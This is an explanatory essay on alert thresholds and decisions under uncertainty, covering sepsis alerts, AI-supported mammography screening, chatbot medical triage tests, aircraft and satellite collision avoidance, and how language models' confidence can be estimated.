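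### Alert fatigue

Net benefit is calculated as if staff act on every true alert. In practice, staff who get too many alerts may start to ignore them, which is known as alert fatigue. Users of most systems respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts, according to the TREWS researchers quoted in Freethink. Clinicians evaluated almost 90% of TREWS alerts. In San Diego, where each nurse got an average of 1.65 COMPOSER alerts a month, nurses closed only 5.9% without responding, and they answered more than half by saying they would notify a doctor immediately. This suggests that staff pay attention when alerts are rare, although these hospitals also put a lot of effort into training.

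Frequent alerts can also upset the people who receive them. MedCity News (2021) reported concern that repeated Epic warnings were causing nurses "moral distress", because each warning made them wonder whether they were failing the patient.

A lower threshold can therefore flag more sepsis cases but lead staff to find fewer. Suppose a hospital gets 240 alerts, 40 of them true, and staff check 90% of all alerts. They will find 36 cases. If a lower threshold gives 500 alerts, 45 of them true, and staff now check only 70%, they will find about 32. Before lowering the threshold, a hospital should estimate this effect by recording how often staff respond at different alert rates.

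Many hospitals mute repeat alerts. In San Diego, COMPOSER sent no more alerts about a patient for 8 to 12 hours after a nurse responded. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce the number of alerts from Epic's new model, but that most of the remaining alerts would still be false. Muting can also block true alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after every alert, the AUC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. They think this is because patients who develop sepsis often set off a false alert earlier in their stay, and the mute then blocks the true one. Hospitals might block fewer true alerts by ending the mute early if a patient's score rises sharply.

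## Mammogram screening and triage advice from chatbots

Sepsis alerts tell hospital staff which patients to check. In breast cancer screening, a radiologist reads every mammogram (breast X-ray), and AI software can help decide whether a second radiologist should also read it. People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms have less protection, because they may get a single recommendation that no clinician has checked.

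### One radiologist or two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, but several countries have too few radiologists to keep this up, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested a way to reduce that workload at four sites in southwest Sweden.

Software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9 (low and intermediate risk), and two read those scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

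Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women to the groups after a radiographer had taken their images. The women and radiographers didn't know who was in which group, but the radiologists did. The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with later results on interval cancers from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026). Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due.

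| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and screening found 76 more cancers with only seven more false positives. Of the extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were *in situ*, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue.

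Finding more cancers doesn't help women if the extra ones would never have harmed them, so interval cancers were the trial's main outcome. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not show that AI prevents interval cancers. It did rule out a 20% rise, which the researchers had set in advance as the condition for accepting AI-supported screening.

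The interval cancer rates work out to about 82 women with AI and 93 without. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Apart from chance differences between the groups, the other 65 or so must be cancers that would have been found at a later screening or never. Finding them early could save lives or lead to needless treatment, and we can't tell from these results which is more common.

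### Why a ranking was enough

Transpara's score is a ranking, not a probability. The manufacturer sets the scale so that roughly a tenth of screening examinations get each score, and the meaning of a score depends on the software version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions on Norwegian screening data. The version MASAI used gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, while a newer version gave it to 93.5%.

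We can roughly estimate the chance of cancer from these figures by assuming that screening can find 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, as in MASAI's AI group, and that a tenth of examinations score 10. At a score of 10, the chance is about 5.6% with the older version and 6.0% with the newer one. At lower scores, it is about 0.09% with the older version and 0.05% with the newer one.

MASAI didn't need these numbers to choose which images a second radiologist should read. A second reading takes about the same effort for any image, and a clinic can do only so many, so it should start with the images most likely to show cancer. Converting the scores to probabilities would not change the order. The probabilities do matter for deciding how many images to read twice. With the older version, second readers would look at about 18 images per cancer among those scored 10, but about 1,100 per cancer among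 those with lower scores, and the first reader would find many of those cancers anyway.

MASAI is weaker evidence about triggers than its results might suggest, because the trial didn't compare different triggers. The increase in cancers found probably came from the highlighted areas and from radiologists knowing which examinations had high scores, since cutting second readings can't by itself find more cancers. Too low a score also does less harm in this design than in a sepsis alert system, because the mammogram still gets one reader, while the sepsis patient gets no alert.

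In the Norwegian data, both versions gave a score of 10 to only about 45% of the examinations that preceded an interval cancer. Under MASAI's rule, a single radiologist would have read the rest.

### Learning when to defer

MASAI's researchers chose the cut-off between 9 and 10 in advance. In 2023, Google researchers published CoDoC, a system that learns from past cases when to leave a decision to a clinician (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*).

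CoDoC is added to an existing diagnostic model and does not process the images itself. For each past case, it needs the model's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's opinion and whether the patient had the disease. From these it estimates how reliable the model and the clinicians are at each score. It then accepts the model's answer in the score ranges where the model did better and defers to a clinician in the others.

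On past mammograms from the UK, CoDoC gave 25% fewer false positives than two readers with an arbitrator, without missing more cancers, and would have cut clinicians' workload by 66%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of the five commercial models tested.

Deferring to the clinician when the model is unsure helps only if the clinician is more likely than the model to be right, as this invented set of 1,000 cases shows.

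| Model's score | Cases | Model's errors | Clinician's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 600 | 6 | 18 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 200 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 100 | 35 | 45 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 100 | 8 | 5 |

The model alone makes 89 errors and the clinician alone makes 88. If the model defers whenever its score is between 0.2 and 0.8, where it is least sure, the total falls to 79. But the clinician makes more errors than the model on cases between 0.5 and 0.8, and slightly fewer on cases above 0.8. Deferring only where the clinician does better reduces the total to 66. A real system would also need to weight missed cancers more heavily than false positives, as net benefit does for sepsis alerts.

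The best range for deferral therefore depends on who reads the deferred cases. A hospital with less experienced radiologists should defer less often, even with the same model and patients. It needs enough past cases in each score range to measure its own radiologists' errors.

CoDoC was tested on past cases, but a related method has since been tested in live screening in Germany. Software labelled the least suspicious examinations as normal, warned radiologists if they judged an examination normal that it had rated highly suspicious, and made no comment on the rest. Two radiologists still read every examination. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) covers 463,094 women. Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and the recall rate was no higher with the software. The trial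 was not randomised, and radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups may have differed in ways the analysis didn't correct for. The software also used only the model's confidence and didn't compare it with the radiologists' record.

### When the reviewer follows the machine

Deferring a case to a clinician assumes that the clinician will judge it independently. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 45% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

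This can undo much of the benefit of deferring. For scores between 0.2 and 0.5 in the table above, the clinician makes 20 errors and the model makes 40. A clinician who sees the model's answer and copies it half the time would make about 30. CoDoC could not account for these extra errors if its training data came from clinicians working without AI.

One remedy is to hide the model's result until the radiologists have given their own. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, that did this. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI result, and any examination above a set risk score went to a group discussion even if neither had flagged it. This keeps the results independent, unlike those from the faulty Nevada earthquake stations, but it doesn't reduce the number of first readings. MASAI reduced the number of readings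 by letting the radiologists see the scores, but this created a risk that they would rely on them.

### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it within days. They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each with and without test results, and ran the resulting 60 vignettes under 16 conditions each, for a total of 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had made a misleading remark, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance.

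The chatbot had to choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had already set the right answers. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring letters.

Of the responses to vignettes with a single right answer, 64 concerned emergencies. The chatbot *under-triaged* 33 of these (52%), recommending less urgent care than the patient needed. All 33 answers were C. It recommended too much care in 65% of responses about patients who could have stayed at home, though it never recommended an emergency department for them.

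The 52% comes from only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the main artery, the chatbot chose D every time. One of the journal's reviewers pointed out that the 16 conditions mostly didn't change the answers, so the 960 responses amount to fewer separate tests than that number suggests.

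The chatbot was prompted for a confidence figure, which could in principle have triggered a referral to a nurse. Ramaswamy told the reviewers that average confidence was 79.3% for right answers and 76.1% for wrong ones. When he compared answers to the same vignette, he found no significant link between confidence and accuracy.

ChatGPT Health has a separate trigger for showing a banner with a suicide crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt described only symptoms and in none when the prompt also included normal test results. Normal blood tests don't make such a patient safer, so the trigger depended on something irrelevant to the danger.

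OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) reports that the company said the chatbot is built for conversations with follow-up questions and that only a limited number of people had access to it. The test's prompt required the chatbot to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

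### One letter or a plan

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models the same 60 vignettes in four formats. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter | 17% |
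| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |

Two other language models converted the free text into letters and coded every under-triaged answer as a C. Many of these answers were plans. For the patient with ketoacidosis and no test results, the tested models advised checking glucose and ketones at once, getting medical care that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. Across all the vignettes, 60% of the free-text answers made the advice to seek more urgent care depend on information the model didn't have.

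Such a plan gives the patient a trigger to apply to information the model can't get. This can be more useful than a letter or a probability if the patient has a glucose meter and follows the instructions, but scoring the plan as a C leaves out that benefit. The table doesn't prove that the models' underlying judgement stayed the same, though, because the models generated new answers for each format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tested the models directly, not the ChatGPT Health product.

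The asthma case without test results was the only one that models under-triaged in every format, but the physician who checked the scoring did not agree that it had to be a D.

### "Most likely harmless" and "go to hospital now"

The asthma patient in the test had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. The patient's peak flow, or how fast a person can breathe out, was 320 litres a minute, against a personal best of 520. According to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the chatbot repeatedly treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

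Suppose a patient like this has a 90% chance of recovering at home, a 7% chance of needing treatment in the next day or two, and a 3% chance of respiratory failure tonight. These probabilities are invented, as are the losses in the next table, where a needless night in an emergency department counts as 10 units. For simplicity, suppose also that going to the emergency department now prevents all the harm from the illness.

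| Advice | Recovers (90%) | Needs treatment soon (7%) | Fails tonight (3%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 50 | 2,000 | 63.5 |
| See a doctor in 24 to 48 hours | 3 | 3 | 2,000 | 62.9 |
| Go to hospital now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A chatbot can truthfully say "This is most likely harmless", because nine in ten such patients will recover at home. It should still say "Go to hospital now", because the other outcomes are bad enough that this advice leads to by far the least harm on average. A chatbot that bases its advice only on the most likely diagnosis will give these patients the wrong advice.

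The appointment has almost as high an expected loss as staying at home because it comes too late for the 3%. With these losses, going to hospital is better than the appointment once the chance of respiratory failure tonight is above about 0.35%. A physician who thinks the chance is lower than that could reasonably choose C. Physicians who disagree about the letter may disagree about the probability or about the losses, and the letter alone isn't enough to tell which.

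Test designers sometimes count attention to unlikely dangers as a mistake. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the online symptom checker of Britain's National Health Service. Both chatbots sent all five emergencies to hospital, while the symptom checker missed one. For a kidney infection, both chatbots recommended more urgent care than the standard called for, and Gemini mentioned that the infection could progress to kidney damage or sepsis. The study attributes such advice to potential risk rather than the patient's current condition. Under the cost-loss rule, potential risk should determine the advice, though the risk may have been too small to justify the extra urgency.

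More than 40 million people were using ChatGPT for health questions every day, according to OpenAI data reported by Medical Economics. If 1% of them went to an emergency department unnecessarily, that would add 400,000 visits a day, and the delays would harm other patients. The estimated harm of a needless visit should include this harm to others, which raises the threshold for sending someone.

### Good ranking, badly placed thresholds

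Chatbots can also overstate urgency, the opposite of ChatGPT Health's error. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 112 psychiatric vignettes with four levels of urgency. The models under-triaged only 23 of 415 emergency cases (5.5%), each time by one level. In 763 of their 786 errors, they recommended care that was too urgent. Models that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate the urgency of other cases more.

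The models ranked the cases similarly by urgency and differed mainly in their thresholds between levels. Weilnhammer and colleagues derived a relabelling rule for each model, such as lowering some of its higher ratings by one level, and then applied the rules to new messages about the same patients. Accuracy improved, and the models missed no more emergencies than before. As with Transpara, a ranking can be useful once someone sets the thresholds, but these rules still need testing on new patients.

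The models stated "high" confidence in 95.6% of the cases with available ratings, including all 23 missed emergencies. These ratings varied too little for a hospital to set a useful threshold on them, as it could with a score that varies with risk.

### Advice during a conversation

OpenAI's objection to one-message tests is fair, because the answer to a good follow-up question can change the advice completely. *CARE-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a user with a vague symptom. If the user then reports weakness on one side of the body, the right advice is emergency care. If the user reports only a skipped meal and a quick recovery, brief self-care advice may be enough.

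However, conversation helps only if the model uses the patient's answers. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that models doing triage step by step stay too close to the patient's first complaint. Ramaswamy and colleagues saw a similar effect from misleading remarks by friends or relatives. In vignettes with two acceptable answers, the remarks raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%.

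People can also fail to benefit from good advice. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* describes a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues in which 1,298 British adults worked through medical scenarios. The models alone chose the right level of care 56% of the time, but people using them did so less than 45% of the time, no better than people who used whatever other sources they liked. The models were older than those in the 2026 tests, but part of the problem was that users often left out symptoms the models needed.

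## Collision avoidance for aircraft and satellites

When onboard equipment issues a collision warning with an instruction to climb or descend, standard procedures require pilots to follow it over an air traffic controller's instruction, so the rule that generates it largely determines what the aircraft does. Large aircraft have used a rule based on point estimates since the 1990s, and a newer system based on a probability distribution performs better in simulations. Satellite operators already act on a probability of collision, but that probability can fall when tracking gets worse.

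### TCAS: projecting a straight line

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is compulsory on large passenger and cargo aircraft. It sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude, and it uses the time each reply takes to calculate how far away the aircraft is. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how TCAS turns these measurements into an instruction.

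TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines and calculates the time until the aircraft are closest. If they are flying straight at each other, this time is the distance divided by the closing speed, so two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have 30 seconds. When both the time and the projected miss distance are below set limits, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, which tells the pilot how fast to climb or descend. To choose one, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to respond, and picks the direction that gives more separation. It then picks the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that keeps the aircraft far enough apart.

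TCAS uses a single best estimate of each aircraft's position and speed. Its designers allowed for errors by adding many special rules. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes one that withholds the advisory when the other aircraft's track is very uncertain. Even so, simulations suggest that TCAS makes a mid-air collision about 8 times less likely if one aircraft has it, and about 62 times less likely if both have it and their pilots respond.

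TCAS also gives many unnecessary alerts. In some situations, more than 80% of its alerts occur during normal procedures with no risk of collision. For example, it can give an alert when a climbing aircraft is about to level off 1,000 feet below another, because a straight-line projection shows the aircraft climbing through the other's altitude.

The projection can also fail when a pilot does something unexpected. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, TCAS told one crew to climb and another to descend. The first crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead, and the aircraft collided. Kochenderfer and colleagues say that TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its instruction to the second crew, but its rules did not allow this.

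### ACAS X: choosing the lowest expected cost

The replacement, Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), looks up the penalty for each manoeuvre in a table that its developers calculate in advance. They divide the possible situations into up to 10 million *states*, each combining the aircraft's relative altitude, their vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The developers assign a large penalty to a near mid-air collision and small penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

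A computer then works backwards from the moment of a possible collision. For each state, it calculates the average penalty for each manoeuvre over what might happen next, including random accelerations by the other aircraft and slow or fast responses by the pilot. In 2012 this took about ten minutes on a desktop computer.

The table covers uncertainty about the future, but ACAS X is also uncertain about where the aircraft are now. Every second, it uses new sensor measurements to update a probability distribution over the states. For each manoeuvre a, it calculates

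expected cost of a = Σₛ b(s) × Q(s, a),

where b(s) is the probability that the aircraft are in state s, and Q(s, a) is the cost in the table for manoeuvre a in that state. It then chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest total. This extends the cost-loss rule to a choice among many actions.

Suppose another aircraft is at almost the same altitude, with a 70% chance of being slightly higher and a 30% chance of being slightly lower.

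| Instruction | Cost if the other aircraft is above (70%) | Cost if it is below (30%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for now | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Climb | 100 | 3 | 70.9 |
| Descend | 3 | 100 | 32.1 |

A system that used only the most likely state would tell the pilot to descend. Waiting is the better choice under the weighted sum, because there is a 30% chance that descending would take the pilot towards the other aircraft. The sum also counts the risk of needing a more urgent manoeuvre later as a disadvantage of waiting. Descending becomes the best choice once the chance that the other aircraft is above reaches about 82%.

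Kochenderfer and colleagues found the same behaviour in a simplified version of ACAS X. When both aircraft were level and at nearly the same altitude, the system delayed the alert until it was clearer which aircraft would end up higher. This surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, because TCAS has no such delay.

The simplified version also gave no alert in the last five seconds before a collision, because it assumed that pilots take exactly five seconds to respond. A trigger based only on the probability of collision would have gone off then, when an alert could no longer help. The full version allows for pilots who respond faster.

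### Simulations, flight tests and adoption

Kochenderfer and colleagues compared TCAS and ACAS X in simulated encounters, some of them based on radar recordings. They counted near mid-air collisions, in which aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. TCAS reduced the risk to 9.0% of what it would have been without any system, and ACAS X reduced it to 4.8%.

ACAS X also gave 40% fewer alerts than TCAS overall. It gave 78% fewer when aircraft were meant to pass 1,000 feet apart vertically, and 56% fewer when they were meant to pass 500 feet apart. But it gave 38% more when aircraft were approaching parallel runways, because the developers had not included these approaches in their model.

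These results don't show how much of the improvement came from using a distribution, because ACAS X also replaced hand-written rules with an optimised table. The costs in the table aren't measured losses. Developers spent 15 months adjusting the system until it gave an acceptable balance between safety and alerts.

Passenger jets now collide about once in 650 million flight hours, which is too rare for flight tests to measure whether ACAS X reduces collisions. Katz and colleagues report that the developers flew 279 scripted encounters to check their simulations and get pilots' reactions, and found several performance problems. Pilots then used ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, across the United States for nine months, which led to changes in its traffic alerts and tracking. But the evidence that ACAS X reduces collisions still depends on how realistic the simulated encounters are.

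RTCA, an American standards body, accepted ACAS X as the next standard in September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). In Europe, large aircraft may carry either ACAS Xa or the current version of the older system, according to Aviacionline's *EU Updates Air Transport Regulations to Allow Advanced Collision Avoidance Systems*.

In the United States, pressure to adopt ACAS X grew after a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, DC, in January 2025. Katz and colleagues say that TCAS performed as intended. The Air Current reports that, according to federal investigators, ACAS X on the helicopter would have given its crew a traffic alert 73 seconds before impact. This supports fitting more aircraft with warning equipment, but it is little evidence on whether probabilities work better than point estimates. AIN (2026) reported in June that the investigators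 wanted ACAS X on new and existing aircraft that must carry TCAS. Two bills in Congress differed on what to require and when.

### Probability dilution

Satellite operators can usually predict close approaches days in advance, so they have time to decide whether to move. They estimate the two objects' relative position at their closest approach, and how large the error in that estimate might be. They then calculate the probability of a collision, which is the share of the resulting probability distribution that falls inside a circle whose radius is the combined radius of the two objects. Operators commonly start to consider a manoeuvre when this probability is above about 1 in 10,000.

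If the error is the same in every direction and large compared with the circle, the probability is approximately

R² / (2σ²) × e^(−d² / (2σ²)),

where d is the estimated miss distance, R is the combined radius and σ is the standard deviation of the error. The table gives the result for an estimated miss of 200 m and a combined radius of 10 m.

| Position error (σ) | Probability of collision | Above 1 in 10,000? |
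|---|---|---|
| 20 m | Effectively zero | No |
| 141 m | 9.2 in 10,000 | Yes |
| 500 m | 1.8 in 10,000 | Yes |
| 2 km | 0.12 in 10,000 | No |

With an error of 20 m, the objects are almost certain to miss each other. With an error of 2 km, the operator has little idea where they will pass, but the probability of a collision is again below the threshold. The distribution is so spread out that hardly any of it falls inside a circle 10 m in radius. This effect is called *probability dilution*. In this example, the operator would consider moving only if the error was between about 65 m and 690 m.

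Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, point out that poor tracking limits how high the calculated collision probability can go. Even if the best estimate is a direct hit, the probability can't be more than about R² / (2σ²), where R is the combined radius of the two objects and σ is the tracking error. If R is 10 m and σ is more than 707 m, the probability stays below 1 in 10,000, so no estimate can set off a trigger at that level.

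A group at NASA classes a collision risk as high when the probability exceeds 4.4 in 10,000. At that threshold, it would have a calculated 91% chance of recognising a coming head-on collision as high risk when the position error is 10 times the two objects' combined radius, 65% when it is 20 times, and zero above about 34 times. Errors of hundreds of metres are normal, and they can reach kilometres in predictions made more than a week ahead.

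In *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 predictions for two objects heading for a direct hit, with a prediction error of 100 m and a combined radius of 10 m. In 2% of the predictions, the calculated collision probability fell below the threshold of 1 in 10,000. An operator who thought this threshold meant a 1 in 10,000 chance of dismissing a real collision would be wrong by a factor of 200.

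In the levee example from the first section, a wider forecast with a mean of 4 m always gave a higher probability of flooding, because a flood includes every water level above 5 m. But a collision happens only within a small area, so a wide enough distribution puts most of its probability outside that area and lowers the probability of a collision.

### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues prove that a similar problem exists whenever someone uses noisy data to calculate an ordinary continuous probability distribution for a fixed but unknown quantity. Their *false confidence theorem* states that there is some false statement to which the method will give a probability of at least 99% at least 95% of the time. The same holds for any other choice of high probability and high frequency.

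The proof uses a small region around the true value. The statement "the true value is outside this region" is false, but if the region is small enough, the distribution will nearly always put almost all its probability outside it. Better data may require a smaller region, but one always exists.

This doesn't matter for most decisions. People managing a levee, for example, don't need to know whether the river will crest at almost exactly one particular height. It does matter for satellites, because the small region is the area where the objects would collide, and the false statement is that they will miss.

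Balch and colleagues blame the basic rule that the probabilities of a collision and a miss must add up to one. An analyst with poor data may have little reason to believe either outcome, but if the probability of a collision is low, the probability of a miss must be high. They conclude that assigning probabilities to a fixed fact, as Bayesian statisticians do, isn't generally safe.

### What a Bayesian can reply

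The theorem describes how often a method will mislead people when a particular thing is true, such as two satellites being on a collision course. An operator deciding whether to use fuel doesn't know whether they are, and needs to know how likely a collision is given the data. That probability can be low even if the trigger would miss every real collision.

Suppose a million close approaches all have an estimated miss of 200 m, an error of 2 km and a combined radius of 10 m. Suppose also that, before anyone tracked them, the objects were equally likely to pass anywhere in a much larger area. About 12 of the million pairs will collide, as the calculated probability implies. The trigger will miss all 12. But under the cost-loss rule, moving every time is worthwhile only if a manoeuvre costs less than about 1/80,000 of the loss from a collision. A diluted probability can therefore be calibrated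 and lead to the right decision.

Hejduk, Snow and Newman, writing for NASA's collision-risk programme, reach a similar practical conclusion in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*. They accept that a diluted probability can create a false sense of safety, but say operators should treat it like any other probability when deciding whether to manoeuvre.

This reply depends on the starting assumption, which Bayesians call a prior. Carpenter and colleagues point out that the implicit prior in the usual calculation is that the objects are equally likely to pass each other anywhere in infinite space. Limiting this to the area that operators search for close approaches usually makes little difference. They also tried to estimate a prior from past encounters and got an average miss distance of about 5 km, which they found surprisingly small and thought might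 be due to numerical problems.

It is also hard to check whether the probabilities are calibrated. Carpenter and colleagues identify only one collision that counts as a missed detection, the 2009 collision between the satellites Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251. In *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, Morris, Hejduk and Newman warn that adding up the probabilities from many encounters may not give the true long-run number of collisions.

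Organisations that supply tracking data sometimes overstate the error to be cautious, but this can make satellites look safer. In the earlier example, doubling the error from 141 m to 283 m would lower the collision probability from 9.2 to 4.9 in 10,000.

### Requiring evidence of a miss

One remedy is to treat a collision as possible until the data rule it out. Balch and colleagues propose drawing a region around each satellite that has a 99.9% chance of containing its true position, and moving a satellite if the regions overlap or come within the satellites' combined radius of each other. If the errors are normal and unbiased, this rule misses at most about 0.23% of the pairs that are on a collision course, however poor the tracking is.

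Carpenter and colleagues use a significance test instead. It asks how often an estimate at least this far from a collision would occur if the satellites were really going to collide. For a direct hit, with the same error in every direction, the answer is

e^(−d² / (2σ²)).

This formula omits the first factor of the collision probability, R² / (2σ²), which causes the dilution. For an estimated miss of 200 m, it gives effectively zero at an error of 20 m, 37% at 141 m and 99.5% at 2 km, so worse tracking always makes a collision harder to rule out. These figures are not probabilities of collision. With the threshold of about 1% that Carpenter and colleagues suggest, the operator could dismiss the encounter only once the error was below about 66 m.

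The drawback of the significance test is a large number of false alerts. Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, tried both methods on more than 75,000 close approaches recorded by NASA, using data from about 12 hours before each one. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the collision probability flagged 315 of them and the significance test flagged 11,576. Raising the test's threshold to 10% reduced its total to 5,246, but it then missed 79 of the 315 that the collision probability had flagged. None of the approaches ended in a collision, so the comparison can't show which method would have prevented more collisions.

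Each unnecessary manoeuvre uses fuel and interrupts the satellite's work, and an operator could have to make hundreds a year. The test would be easier to justify for an operator who could tolerate more manoeuvres, or for a collision that would create an unusual amount of debris.

### Maximum probability and better tracking

Some operators still use the collision probability but correct it when it is diluted. Satcat, a software tool for satellite operators, flags diluted encounters and reports the highest probability that a smaller error would give for the same estimated miss distance. In the earlier example, this maximum is 9.2 in 10,000, so the operator would consider moving the satellite even with an error of 2 km.

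When the error is the same in every direction, the maximum probability is approximately R² / (2.718 × d²), where R is the combined radius and d is the estimated miss distance, so it no longer depends on the actual error. For a combined radius of 10 m, it exceeds 1 in 10,000 whenever the estimated miss distance is less than about 607 m. Once tracking is poor, this remedy is therefore equivalent to a point-estimate trigger with a fixed threshold of about 607 m.

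If two satellites were heading for a direct hit and the error was 2 km, the estimated miss distance would usually be more than a kilometre. The maximum-probability rule would catch only about 4.5% of such collisions. Balch and colleagues also doubted this approach would work, but had not ruled it out.

Better tracking helps whichever rule the operator uses. Balch and colleagues say that when a close approach is several days away, it is usually best to collect more data before deciding, as long as this leaves time to move. Operators can expect the collision probability to rise at first as the tracking error shrinks, and often to fall later. Carpenter and colleagues describe this pattern for the asteroid 2024 YR4. For the satellites TIMED and Cosmos 2221, the probability kept rising until they passed each other without colliding.

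A low probability several days ahead is therefore not enough to dismiss an encounter. Operators could also report the highest probability that the current tracking could have produced. With a tracking error of 2 km and a combined radius of 10 m, this maximum is about 1 in 80,000, so the result would have been below the threshold wherever the satellites were heading. The software could label such an encounter "undetermined", much as COMPOSER does with unfamiliar patients, and flag it for more tracking.

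## Language models that state their confidence or decline to answer

Tracking software calculates the probability of a satellite collision from a model of its own measurement errors. A language model has no comparable calculation for the chance that its answer is right, so developers have to estimate that chance in other ways. They can then use the estimate as a trigger, so that the system answers if the estimate is high enough and otherwise declines or defers to a person or a stronger model.

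### Four ways to get a probability

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. For a multiple-choice question, a developer can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. But these numbers measure how likely the model is to write an answer, which may differ from how likely the answer is to be true. In free text, a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and each wording gets only part of the probability. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning usually contains the answer already, so the probability of repeating it is almost 100%, even if the reasoning was a guess. Companies that sell access to their models also often hide the token probabilities.

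Developers can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any model and takes little compute, but the model generates the percentage the same way it generates any other text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that models learn how people express confidence, not how often those people are right.

A third method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the same answer comes back. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes asking a popular chatbot for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the company's researchers, and getting three different dates. The disagreement is good evidence that the chatbot was guessing. But a model can also be consistently wrong, because its repeated answers share its faults, much as three of the Nevada earthquake stations shared a faulty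 communications link. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, but every reply was 2 or 3. One of those must have come up at least five times, so counting agreement would give a wrong answer a confidence of 50% or more.

The fourth method relies on a *probe*, a small statistical model that uses the numbers inside the language model to predict whether its answer is right. Developers train the probe on past answers they have marked right or wrong, so it may not work on other kinds of question.

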